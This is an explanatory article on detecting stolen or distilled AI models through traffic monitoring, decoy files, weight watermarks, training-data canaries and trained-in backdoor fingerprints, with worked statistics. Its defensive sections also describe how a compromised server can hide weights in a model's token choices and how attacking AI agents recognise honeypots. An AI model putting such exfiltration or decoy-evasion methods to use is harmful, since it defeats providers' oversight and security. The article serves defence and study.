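# Detecting stolen and illicitly distilled AI models with traps, canaries and fingerprints

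## What can be stolen and what a detector can show

Detecting model theft means finding out whether somebody has copied an AI model, or trained another model on its answers, without the owner's permission. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and gets replies. A thief could take either the weights file or the model's replies from such a company, here called the provider.

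### Copying the weights and training on the outputs

Weight theft means copying the file, whether through a network intrusion, an employee or a leak. Whoever holds the file can run the model on their own machines, train it a little further (fine-tuning) and offer it under a new name, without contacting the owner again. Distillation requires no break-in. A developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on its responses. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can reproduce valuable skills without recovering the teacher's weights or training data. Guarding the weight file therefore doesn't prevent distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes this point about US companies' spending on cybersecurity and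 insider-threat programmes.

The two routes leave different traces. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and keeps signs of that start. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests based on one such sign, the order of a network's hidden units, which each compute one intermediate number. The units could be in any order without changing the output, so two models with separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps the original's order. Among 21 models of the Llama 2 design, the tests identified all 69 pairs that shared an origin. Some of those pairs included Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French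 company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

A distilled student starts from random weights or from the weights of a third model, so it contains none of the teacher's weights. For that reason, Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. The student instead learns the teacher's behaviour, including its characteristic phrasings, patterns of reasoning and next-word probabilities. Behaviour is harder to use as evidence, because models trained on the same public text resemble each other anyway. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes detection from the finished student alone as quite difficult, but easier when the investigator also has an earlier version of the same student and can measure the direction in which it changed.

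A thief can also combine the routes. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) simulates someone who steals a model, distils it into a student of a different design and publishes only the student's text. Comparing weights would not reveal this theft. But the stolen model had a watermark, a statistical pattern in its choice of words, and the student's text showed the same pattern after the student was trained on the model's continuations of 40,000 text fragments.

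### How distillers use a teacher's answers

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them and trains the student to reproduce the answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains that reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, are more useful than answers alone because they also teach the student how to break down a problem. Several providers now show customers only a summary of the working. Distillers respond with prompts designed to draw out the working itself, for instance by asking the model to explain how one might have reached a given answer.

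CNAS lists four uses of a teacher: writing synthetic training data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data (removing duplicates, errors and junk) and grading. Grading is used in reinforcement learning, where a student attempts a problem many times and a reward steers it towards the attempts that worked. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a student has correctly converted a whole codebase into another programming language takes a very capable grader, and the teacher can fill that role. A student trained on the teacher's prose can pick up its habits from thousands of pages, but one that received only scores has seen hardly any of the teacher's wording, so tests for that wording will probably find little.

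Legitimate users make all of these requests too. A textbook writer may want worked solutions, and a firm testing its customer-service bot may want a strong model to grade the transcripts. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Black Forest Labs did with its premium image generator. OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, reviews the methods of extraction and acknowledges that each also has benign uses. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reproduces a typical prompt from a distillation campaign, which simply asks for an expert data analyst who gives insights with complete and transparent reasoning.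 The company became suspicious because of the tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Distillation is unauthorised when the developer breaks the provider's terms of use or gets round its access restrictions. Some policy papers call this "adversarial distillation", but they don't agree on what the term covers. The Frontier Model Forum applies it to malicious actors in general, whereas CNAS reserves it for extraction that serves a foreign adversary or companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. A domestic start-up that trained on a competitor's outputs in breach of contract would fall outside the CNAS definition.

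### Three claims inside one accusation

An accusation of unauthorised distillation usually combines three claims: that somebody collected the teacher's outputs on a large scale (extraction), that those outputs went into training a particular model (training), and that a named organisation was responsible (attribution). Any of them can be true without the others. A company may collect a million answers to compare products and never train on them. A model may have a teacher's habits because its developer trained on web pages full of that teacher's text, or on the outputs of another student model, without querying the teacher. A reseller's account may carry traffic from many customers, which can make attribution difficult.

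Evidence for the extraction claim comes from the provider's own records of how many prompts arrived, how similar they were and how the accounts behaved. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) contrasts this kind of monitoring, which can raise an alarm during the extraction, with watermarks and fingerprints, which give evidence of copying afterwards. The provider's logs don't record what a customer did with the text, so the training claim requires someone to examine the suspect model. The attribution claim draws on evidence such as payment details and network addresses, and is somewhat easier to support when the suspect model has been released, because a released model has a publisher.

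Published accusations do not always distinguish between extraction, training on the extracted answers, and who was responsible. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026, it cited network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in one case a match with the laboratory's public product plans. This is evidence of extraction and of who did it. Anthropic's post reports no test of any finished student model, so it is an inference that the laboratories trained models on the answers they collected, though a natural one when a rival has made this much effort to collect them. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, asserts both extraction and training and names the companies responsible, without separating the three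 claims.

Benchmark results cannot show whether a model was distilled. CNAS, which favours strong action against distillation, says that Chinese models do relatively well on science and coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles, and that this pattern fits distillation. The pattern fits equally well with developers putting limited resources into skills that customers will pay for.

The same distinction applies to weight theft. A tripwire can show that somebody opened or moved a file, and a comparison of models can show that a suspect model descends from the stolen one. This evidence doesn't necessarily identify who carried out the intrusion, and the publisher of the copy may have got it from someone else.

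### Access to the suspect

How much a test can do depends heavily on the investigator's access to the suspect model. With white-box access, the investigator has the model's weights and architecture. With black-box access, the investigator can only send prompts and read replies. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model, but a model available only through its owner's API stays black-box unless the owner cooperates or a court intervenes. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a short paper on distillation testing, adds a grey-box level, at which the investigator also gets the probabilities the suspect assigns to each possible next token.

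White-box tests, which examine a model's weights, are more reliable than black-box tests, which use only its outputs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to weights being stable and particular to one model, while outputs vary from run to run. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) needs only the student's weights and access to the teacher's API, so an outsider could run such a test without the provider disclosing any secrets.

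### The statistics of a test

Most fingerprint tests use the same statistical method. The investigator starts from a null hypothesis, which defines precisely what it means for the suspect model to be innocent, and computes a score that should be higher for a guilty model. The p-value is the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis were true. The investigator fixes a threshold in advance and flags any suspect whose p-value falls below it. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent models that the test flags, and the detection rate is the share of guilty ones. Judging a test requires both rates, since a test that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

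Chen and Du provide an example small enough to follow by hand. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, and all the students started from Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 50 guilty students on the teacher's reasoning and 50 innocent ones on ordinary reference answers to the same questions. Each model then got a score for how well it predicted the teacher's reasoning, token by token, relative to what was typical of the two groups. With M innocent models, of which k score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

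p = (1 + k) / (M + 1).

If none of the 50 innocent control models matches the suspect's score, k is 0 and p is 1/51, or about 0.02. That is the lowest p-value 50 controls can give, however blatant the copying. With five controls, the lowest would be 1/6, or about 0.17. Scores from a single question caught fewer than one guilty case in ten at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but scores added up over 500 questions separated every guilty model from every innocent one.

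The experiment separated suspects from controls perfectly, but it relied on two conditions that an investigator would seldom have together. The suspects and controls had the same starting model and training recipe, and the method requires the provider to identify questions in its logs that the suspect trained on. The estimate of the false-positive rate is also coarse, because with 50 innocent models it can only change in steps of 2 percentage points.

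The chance that a flagged model was distilled depends on how common distillation is among the models tested, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean a 98 per cent chance that the model was distilled. If an investigator screens 1,000 models, ten of them distilled from the teacher, with a test that flags every distilled model and 2 per cent of the rest, it will flag the ten and about twenty others. Only about a third of the flagged models will have been distilled.

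The meaning of a test result also depends on which models the null hypothesis counts as innocent. Zhu and colleagues test only for a shared random start, so a negative result does not rule out distillation, and a positive one may mean that both models descend from a common ancestor rather than one from the other. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines a derived model as one made by modifying the victim or by distilling it, so a positive result does not show which happened. Innocent controls can mislead if they are too unlike the suspect. In *WoE Wrote It?*, students of an unmarked version of the teacher set off the watermark detector slightly more often than the intended 1 per cent, and the paper advises auditors of distilled students to include such controls when setting the threshold.

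### Choosing a method

The choice of detection method depends largely on what the owner did before the theft. A honeypot is a decoy system or file with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. A canary is a unique planted item whose later appearance elsewhere reveals copying. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives the example of making a model memorise a random string of digits, which works well but requires changing the model first. A backdoor fingerprint is a secret prompt and response that the owner trains into the model. Output watermarks are embedded in the text the model generates. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) chooses the teacher's words to make a student trained on them easier to detect. As *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes, planted safeguards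 cannot protect outputs collected before they were in place. An owner who planted nothing has to look for an intrinsic fingerprint, a trait of the weights or behaviour that identifies the model.

Success also means something different for each method. Liu and colleagues do not combine traffic detectors, altered answers, watermarks and tests of finished models into a single defence score, because a method may spoil a student model's training without identifying anyone, or identify the student without reducing its abilities.

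| Threat | Method | What the owner must do beforehand | Access needed to the suspect | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Honeypots and canary files | Place decoys where only an intruder would look | None | Somebody reached or moved the decoy; it does not show that any model in use is a copy |
| Weight theft | Individually marked copies | Mark each copy and record who received it | White-box, or black-box if the mark shows in replies | Whose copy leaked, though not who leaked it |
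| Weight theft | Backdoor fingerprint | Train the secret prompt and response into the model before release | Black-box | The suspect very probably descends from the marked model |
| Weight theft | Comparison of weights | Nothing, beyond keeping the original | White-box | The models share an origin; it does not show which came first, and it is no test for distillation |
| Unauthorised distillation | Monitoring of API traffic | Keep logs and learn what ordinary use looks like | None | Extraction, and sometimes attribution |
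| Unauthorised distillation | Decoy or altered answers | Decide which accounts get them and record what each received | Black-box | If a planted answer reappears, the suspect's training data probably contained it; if the alteration only lowers the answers' training value, nothing |
| Unauthorised distillation | Output watermark | Mark the outputs before anyone collects them | Black-box; some tests need grey-box | The suspect trained on marked text, obtained directly or through others |
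| Unauthorised distillation | Comparison of behaviour | Nothing planted; the investigator needs innocent control models, and query logs help | Grey-box or white-box for the stronger tests, black-box for the weaker | The suspect resembles the teacher more than the innocent controls do, which supports the training claim |

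## Guarding weight files with decoys, canaries and marked copies

A provider can prepare for theft by planting items that no honest user should touch or possess. Decoys can raise an alarm while an intruder is still inside the network. Marked copies and canaries help later, when a model or dataset turns up somewhere it shouldn't be.

### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy weight file is stored beside the real ones with a plausible name and size, perhaps labelled as a saved version of an unannounced model. No server or training job reads it. The storage system logs every attempt to open or copy the file and alerts the security team. A decoy credential is a password or access key that opens nothing of value, left in a script or configuration file. Any attempt to log in with it triggers an alert. Intruders do look for credentials. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*,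 put fake AI servers on the internet and recorded attempts to read cloud credentials, private login keys and the system's password file.

An alarm from a decoy file identifies an account and a time, though somebody else may have been using the account. If the provider hides a different decoy key in each place, the key that somebody tries also shows which machine or folder they had already read.

Backup software and virus scanners open every file they find, so the security team has to exempt them in advance. Curious employees are a harder problem, because a researcher who comes across an unfamiliar model may load it just to see what it is, and the log entry will look like an insider's first step towards theft. If 2,000 employees can see the folder and one in 200 opens the decoy in a given year, the team will get ten false alarms that year, probably far more than the number of real intrusions.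 Decoy credentials cause fewer false alarms, because an employee is less likely to have an innocent reason for logging in with a key found in a file than for reading the file.

A careful intruder can avoid the decoy by taking only files that a working server has loaded, so an untouched decoy is poor evidence that nothing was stolen. A thief who takes a decoy filled with random numbers will discover the trick as soon as they try to run it. If the decoy instead holds a working but inferior model that the company has never released, the thief may use or sell it, and a comparison of weights can then identify the copy.

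### Decoy endpoints

A honeypot endpoint is a network address that appears to offer a model but serves no real users. Elzer and colleagues' version imitates Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on your own computer. It runs no model, but it lists several as available and returns prepared answers. A more elaborate version also does simple sums, repeats words on request and keeps track of what each visitor has done. The decoy has to be slow to be convincing, so it takes 512 seconds to pretend to download a model with 8 billion weights.

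The researchers ran four of these servers for 84 days in the summer of 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. They recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79 per cent of the requests were only queries about which software or models the server had, though some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners or exploit known flaws.

Elzer and colleagues warn against treating every contact as malicious, because research services such as Shodan and Censys scan the whole internet. Little of the traffic appeared to be aimed at stealing weights. Only 24 requests used Ollama's command for uploading a model to another server, and they gave file paths or web addresses in place of a model's name, which suggests that the senders were probing the software for flaws. A decoy inside a provider's private network would give a more useful alarm because internet scanners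 can't reach it. Its likely visitors are an intruder exploring the network, a curious employee or the company's own inventory software.

Intruders can learn to recognise decoys, and some intruders are now AI agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one automated attacker identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt contained specific clues, and in 19 per cent without them. Designers have responded with decoys that change during the attack. One system, AgentSnare, adds fake files and services based on what the attacking agent has done. Another, BlackSea, plants files that run code on the attacker's machine. This can produce much better evidence of who the attacker is, but a company that tried it might break computer-misuse laws.

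There is little public evidence that frontier laboratories use decoy weight files, credentials or endpoints. Elzer and colleagues work at a Danish university, and *InferD* (2026), an open-source kit for imitating AI servers, came from a project partly funded by the European Union. *HoneyRoute* (2026), which diverts malicious API requests to a decoy model, found no earlier work that placed a honeypot at that point in the system. Frontier laboratories may well have decoys they don't discuss, since describing them would help intruders avoid them.

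### Weights hidden in a model's answers

An intruder who controls the server that runs a model can ignore the decoys, because the real weights are in that server's memory. To get the weights out unnoticed, the intruder can hide them in the model's replies. A model usually has several plausible choices for its next token, and a compromised server can choose among them so that the sequence encodes pieces of the weights file.

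*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes monitoring replies for this kind of leak by rerunning the same prompt on a trusted server and comparing the tokens. Uncompromised servers sometimes produce different tokens too, because small numerical differences can change a close choice between two words. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of theft. The thief must either risk detection or leak so little at a time that the mismatches pass for normal ones.

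*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) adds up the evidence over many replies. It uses an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and tends to rise when mismatches are more common than on trusted traffic. If the server is honest, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. An alarm set at 1,000 therefore has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever going off falsely. By contrast, a security team that recalculated an ordinary p-value every hour would eventually see it fall below 0.02 by chance.

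The guarantee assumes that traffic from honest servers resembles the trusted traffic the researchers used to calibrate the test, so new chips or a software update could undermine it. The researchers tried the method on four models, and their tests included an attacker who changed word choices only where the candidates were nearly tied. One of the three authors works at Anthropic, which shows that a frontier laboratory is interested in the method but not that it uses it.

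### Marking each copy

Providers sometimes share a model's weights, for instance with a customer who wants to run the model on its own machines. They can give each recipient a slightly different copy, with its own mark, and record who received which. If a copy leaks, the owner can read the mark and look up the recipient. A company can also do this internally, with a different mark for each server.

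Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a mark of this kind. It consists of 128 bits that record when and where the copy was made, plus extra bits that allow a decoder to correct errors. The owner spreads these bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the network, changing each weight by a tiny amount,

γ = 6σ / √R,

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen.

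The formula shows how a mark can be both faint and readable. Suppose the owner spreads one bit over R weights, nudging some up and others down in a secret pattern. To read the bit, the owner reverses the sign of the weights that should have gone down, then adds up all R weights. The original values mostly cancel out, to a total of around σ√R. The nudges all add in the same direction, giving Rγ, or 6σ√R, six times as large. With a million chosen weights, each nudge is only 0.6 per cent of σ.

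Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the embedded bits had flipped and the decoder recovered the whole message. This was a light test, since Zhu and colleagues' weight comparison identified Llemma's origin after more than 600,000 times as much further training. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Two recipients who compared their copies could see where the weights differ, and averaging the copies would weaken both marks. A thief could also reorder the network's hidden units, which would move the marked weights. The owner would then have to line the copy up with the original before reading the mark.

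Reading this mark requires white-box access. A successful reading doesn't show whether the recipient, one of its employees or an intruder leaked the copy. The register matters as much as the mark, because a mistake in it would lead investigators to the wrong customer.

The best-known leak of a marked model is Miqu, which appeared online in 2024. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old model. The copy was also quantised (its weights were stored with less precision to save space). The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* gives the same account. Neither report says that the watermark led Mistral to the customer, so Miqu is good evidence that a company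 marked weights before handing them over, but weak evidence that the mark identified the source of the leak.

### Canaries in training data

A provider can also plant canaries in a model's training data. If the model memorises a canary, a copy of its weights will contain it too. If a rival steals the dataset and trains its own model on it, that model may also memorise the canary. The usual method of scoring memorisation comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a privacy study of whether models could reveal private details from their training text, such as credit card numbers.

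They inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a collection of news articles and trained a small model on it. They then calculated how probable the model found that sentence and each of the other sentences that a different nine-digit number would have produced. The planted number came first out of a billion. The runner-up, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less probable. If N is the number of possible canaries and the rank is the planted one's position in the list, with the most probable first, then

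exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank.

A canary ranked first in a list of a billion has an exposure of about 30, the maximum for a list that long. One in the middle has an exposure of 1.

This evidence is sound because the canary is chosen at random. A model that was never trained on the canary may still assign higher probabilities to some numbers than others, but the owner's draw is independent of those probabilities, so the canary is equally likely to land at any rank. The chance that it lands in the top thousand of a billion is one in a million. Carlini and colleagues prove that exposure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible canaries to which the model assigns at least as high a probability. For an innocent model, that share works as a p-value, so an exposure of 10 corresponds to about 0.001. Chen and Du had to train 50 innocent models to reach a p-value of 0.02. Here the unused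 numbers serve as the controls, which takes almost no extra work.

The owner has to draw the canary at random, keep it secret and be able to prove later that it was chosen before the test. The paper's opening example, a US social security number, would be a poor basis for an accusation because a wallet manufacturer printed it on sample cards in the 1930s. It has been famous ever since, so an unrelated model could easily have learned it. An invented fact can also work if the owner draws one of its details at random from a fixed list. For example, the list might hold 200 equally plausible years in which an imaginary bridge was built. If the suspect model ranks the chosen year first, the p-value is only 1 in 200, but the same result on three independent facts would lower it to 1 in 8 million.

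Calculating exposure requires the suspect model's probabilities, and so at least grey-box access. An investigator who can see only text has to prompt the model to complete the sentence, which is less sensitive. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which planted codes in fine-tuning data, ranks the true code against alternatives because ranking can detect slight memorisation that the model's written answers don't show. Ranking a billion alternatives is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimate exposure by fitting a curve to a sample. This is convenient for a privacy audit, but a direct count is safer for an accusation, because a very small p-value from a fitted curve depends on the curve's shape far beyond the data.

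Models do not memorise every canary. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy made the canary 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four copies were enough for complete memorisation. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, learned from billions of words and showed no measurable memorisation of canaries that appeared only once. Even 10,000 copies produced an exposure score of only about 10. Depending on their training settings, models of similar quality also differed greatly in how well they memorised a canary inserted five times. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model was not trained on the canary.

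The owner of a large dataset needs many copies of a canary, but developers routinely remove repeated text before training. Exact deduplication would reduce 10,000 copies to one. Filters that discard unnatural text may remove a random string altogether. An invented fact, described in different words in many documents, is more likely to survive both. This cleaning does not affect a thief's copy of the finished weights, although further training can weaken the model's memorization of the canary. Owners who care mainly about stolen weights can use a backdoor fingerprint instead.

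A canary that appears in a suspect model's output shows that the information reached the model, but not how. The model's developer might have taken the weights or the dataset, or trained on a web page where somebody had posted the canary after the original model revealed it.

### Google's trap for Bing

The same uncertainty about the route arose in 2011, when Google accused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of copying its results. Google had noticed that Bing returned the right page for a misspelt search for an eye operation without correcting the spelling. Search Engine Land's *Google*, an article based on a meeting with the company, describes the trap. Google invented about 100 queries that nobody would type and forced an unrelated page to the top of its results for each. One was "hiybbprqag", which led to a page about seating at a Los Angeles theatre. From 17 December 2010, about 20 engineers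 searched for these terms at home, using Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar switched on, and clicked on the planted results. By the end of the month, some of the planted pages were appearing on Bing. Google compared the planted results to marked banknotes in its account, quoted in CBS News' *Hiybbprqag?*.

Only seven to nine of the 100 queries worked, but that was still strong evidence, because Bing had almost no chance of matching a nonsense word with the same unrelated page by accident. Because so few succeed, it makes sense to plant many canaries. If each has an independent 8 per cent chance of surfacing, ten canaries have a 57 per cent chance of producing at least one hit, and 100 are almost certain to.

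Microsoft did not dispute that the pages had appeared. Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011) says that the company collected click data from customers who had agreed to share it, and that this data was a small part of the more than 1,000 signals used in ranking. By that account, Bing was learning from its users' behaviour everywhere, including on Google. The Google engineer Matt Cutts, in *My thoughts on this week's debate*, concluded that the experiment proved clicks on Google fed into Bing's rankings. He also cited a Microsoft research paper that had extracted spelling corrections specifically from Google's web addresses.

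A reader of his post suggested putting invented words on unrelated websites, clicking on links there and checking whether Bing learned those words too. This control could have helped to settle the matter, because if Bing did learn them, Google's results were probably not a special target. The trap also couldn't measure how much Bing relied on Google for ordinary searches, since Bing had hardly any other information about a nonsense word.

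### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

A canary can also arise by accident. In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text. Users soon noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), Llama3-V's code was very similar to MiniCPM's apart from some renamed variables. Its tokenizer, which splits text into small units for the model to process, contained the same newly invented symbols as MiniCPM's.

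The most persuasive evidence came from Chinese texts written on bamboo more than 2,000 years ago. ModelBest's team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters to train its model. Llama3-V could also read them, and it made the same mistakes. According to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua said that the labelled data had never been public. The shared mistakes are stronger evidence than the shared ability, since two teams working independently would agree on the right answers but seldom make the same errors. However, a p-value cannot be calculated because the errors were not drawn at random from a list of alternatives, and the press reports do not give the number of matching mistakes.

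The weights of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 were available to download, and a copy of them would have had the same ability and made the same errors. This is a simpler explanation than a break-in at the laboratory to steal the unpublished data. The misconduct was presenting the work as new. The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the two students admitted the architecture was "very similar". They withdrew the model and said that a third member, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code. *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* (Zhu and Zhao, 2024) reports one of the students as saying that they had asked Aljadery for proof of originality and for the training code, and had received no reply.

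## Planting a secret response in the model: backdoor fingerprints

To add a backdoor fingerprint, the owner fine-tunes the finished model until it reliably answers a secret prompt with a chosen response, rather than hoping that it memorises a canary in its training data. A stolen copy should give the same response and an unrelated model almost never should, so the owner can test a suspect model with only black-box access. The term "backdoor" comes from an attack in which somebody tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour.

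### The procedure

The owner first writes a set of secret prompts and chooses the model's answer to each. Ordinary users should be unlikely to send these prompts, and other models should be unlikely to give these answers. The owner then fine-tunes the model on these prompt-answer pairs. Training on them alone can damage the model's other abilities, so developers usually mix in ordinary questions with normal answers, or pull the weights back towards their original values during training.

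Before releasing the model, the owner should commit to the list of prompts and responses in a way that nobody can dispute later, for example by publishing a hash of the list. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The list should also state what counts as a match and how many matches the owner will require, since an owner who could relax these rules later could make a weak result look strong.

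When a suspect model appears, the owner sends it the prompts, counts the matches and compares the total with the threshold. Sending the prompts from inconspicuous accounts, mixed in with ordinary questions, makes it harder for the host to recognise the test and block it.

### Instructional Fingerprinting

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the method for models that generate text, and later papers routinely compare their designs with it. Each of its ten secret prompts contained a jumble of classical Chinese characters, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten had the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set had only 60 examples, made up of the ten secret prompts and five ordinary instructions for each. Marking a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one processor.

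The researchers marked 11 models and then fine-tuned them on other data, as a thief might. In the simplest version, only 32 to 44 per cent of the prompts still worked on ten of the models. Another version, which added a component that the owner keeps private, preserved every fingerprint, but checking for them required the suspect's weights. For tests through an API, the researchers rewrote each prompt as a conversation in which the user asks an assistant to decrypt a message. They also trained the model only on the response, so that it didn't also have to learn the random prompt. They tried this version on four models with three fine-tuning datasets each. All the prompts still worked in 11 of the 12 cases, and three-quarters still worked in the other.

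One of the fine-tuned models, based on Llama 2-13B, also gave the secret response to 35.7 per cent of prompts that resembled the secret ones. This makes the fingerprint easier to discover by guessing. It also suggests that the ten secret prompts are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because a model that answers any similar jumble with "hedgehog" would give the secret response to all ten.

### The chance of a false match

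Suppose an owner has 20 secret prompts, an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving each response, and the owner will claim a match if at least five responses agree. If the matches are independent, the probability of a false positive is

P = Σ C(20, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(20 − i), for i from 5 to 20,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of 20. There are 15,504 ways to choose five. The probability that a particular five match and the other 15 do not is 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86 in ten billion. Multiplying the two gives 1.33 in a million, and the chance of six or more matches brings the total to about 1.4 in a million.

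Matches may not be independent, because a tendency that produces one can produce others. An unrelated model might begin most replies with the same word, or its developer might have trained it on a web page that contained the fingerprint. Suppose one unrelated model in 1,000 has a tendency that raises its chance of each match to 30 per cent, while the rest stay at 1 per cent. The average chance of a match barely changes, but the unusual model would reach five matches about 76 per cent of the time. The overall false-positive probability would rise to almost 8 in 10,000, more than 500 times the original figure. In the extreme case, all the prompts share one response and a model gives it either every time or never. Twenty matches would then be no stronger evidence than one, and the false-positive probability would be 1 per cent.

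### Letting a hash choose the responses

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, give each prompt its own response and take the choice out of the owner's hands. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question q, the owner calculates

H = SHA-256(q ‖ all the questions ‖ all the responses),

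where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining the texts end to end. The last byte of H is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the response. Since changing any question changes the hashes of all of them, the owner can't simply pair each question with an answer the suspect already gives. The owner still needs a dated record of the questions, because somebody who could choose them afterwards could try set after set until two happened to match.

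Selecting responses by hash also solves most of the independence problem. As with Carlini and colleagues' random canary, an innocent model's habits make no difference. Its chance of matching any one question is at most 1 in 256, and a match on one question doesn't make a match on the next more likely. (This assumes that no response on the list begins with another one.)

Russinovich and colleagues claim ownership if two of the ten answers match. They put the chance of an accidental match at 1 in 1,000 per answer, which gives a false-positive probability of about 4.5 in 100,000. The 1 in 1,000 estimate comes from tests of the same four models before marking, not from a survey of unrelated models. With the safer figure of 1 in 256, the probability is about 7 in 10,000 for two matches and 7 in a million for three. Requiring a third match would reduce detection only slightly, since a freshly marked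 model gives nearly all ten responses.

Companies that host models usually add a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation. Telling a fingerprinted model to talk like a pirate could stop the fingerprint from working. Russinovich and colleagues therefore trained the fingerprints in alongside many different system prompts. They also included normal answers to closely related questions, so that the model would give the planted responses only to the secret questions. Under seven disruptive system prompts, the average probability of the right response stayed above 99 per cent for questions made of random tokens and was about 83 per cent for questions in natural language. In the same test, asking for a courteous manner reduced the figure for Instructional Fingerprinting to below 4 per cent.

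### Thousands of fingerprints

A host that has seen a secret prompt can block it in future, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, assume that each fingerprint may work only once, and they wanted to plant thousands. Earlier designs that paired natural prompts with random responses damaged the model noticeably after about 256 pairs, because training had to make very improbable responses likely.

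This method uses responses that are unusual but sensible. The prompt is an ordinary opening such as "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". The owner ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. In this example, the model learned to continue with "as enzymes in the body". On average, the unmarked model gave the chosen token a probability of 1.4 per cent.

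The researchers put 24,576 of these pairs into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss on standard tests. In another run, they planted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions. More than 60 per cent of the fingerprints survived.

They also prove a limit on the false-positive rate. If the owner tests M prompts, picks each response from k candidates and requires m matches, the rate is at most

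exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, an innocent model could in the worst case match a third of the prompts, or almost seven out of 20 on average, so the threshold of five in the earlier example would be useless. But if the owner tests 100 prompts and requires 77 matches, an innocent model's chance of reaching that threshold is at most about 3 in 10¹⁷. This calculation also relies on the owner's random draws.

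The worst case is pessimistic, because Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that most public models without the fingerprints gave the chosen responses probabilities well below 10 per cent. Ten prompts were enough to separate fingerprinted models from the others fairly well, but the test included only 14 models without fingerprints, so it could not measure a false-positive rate below about 7 per cent.

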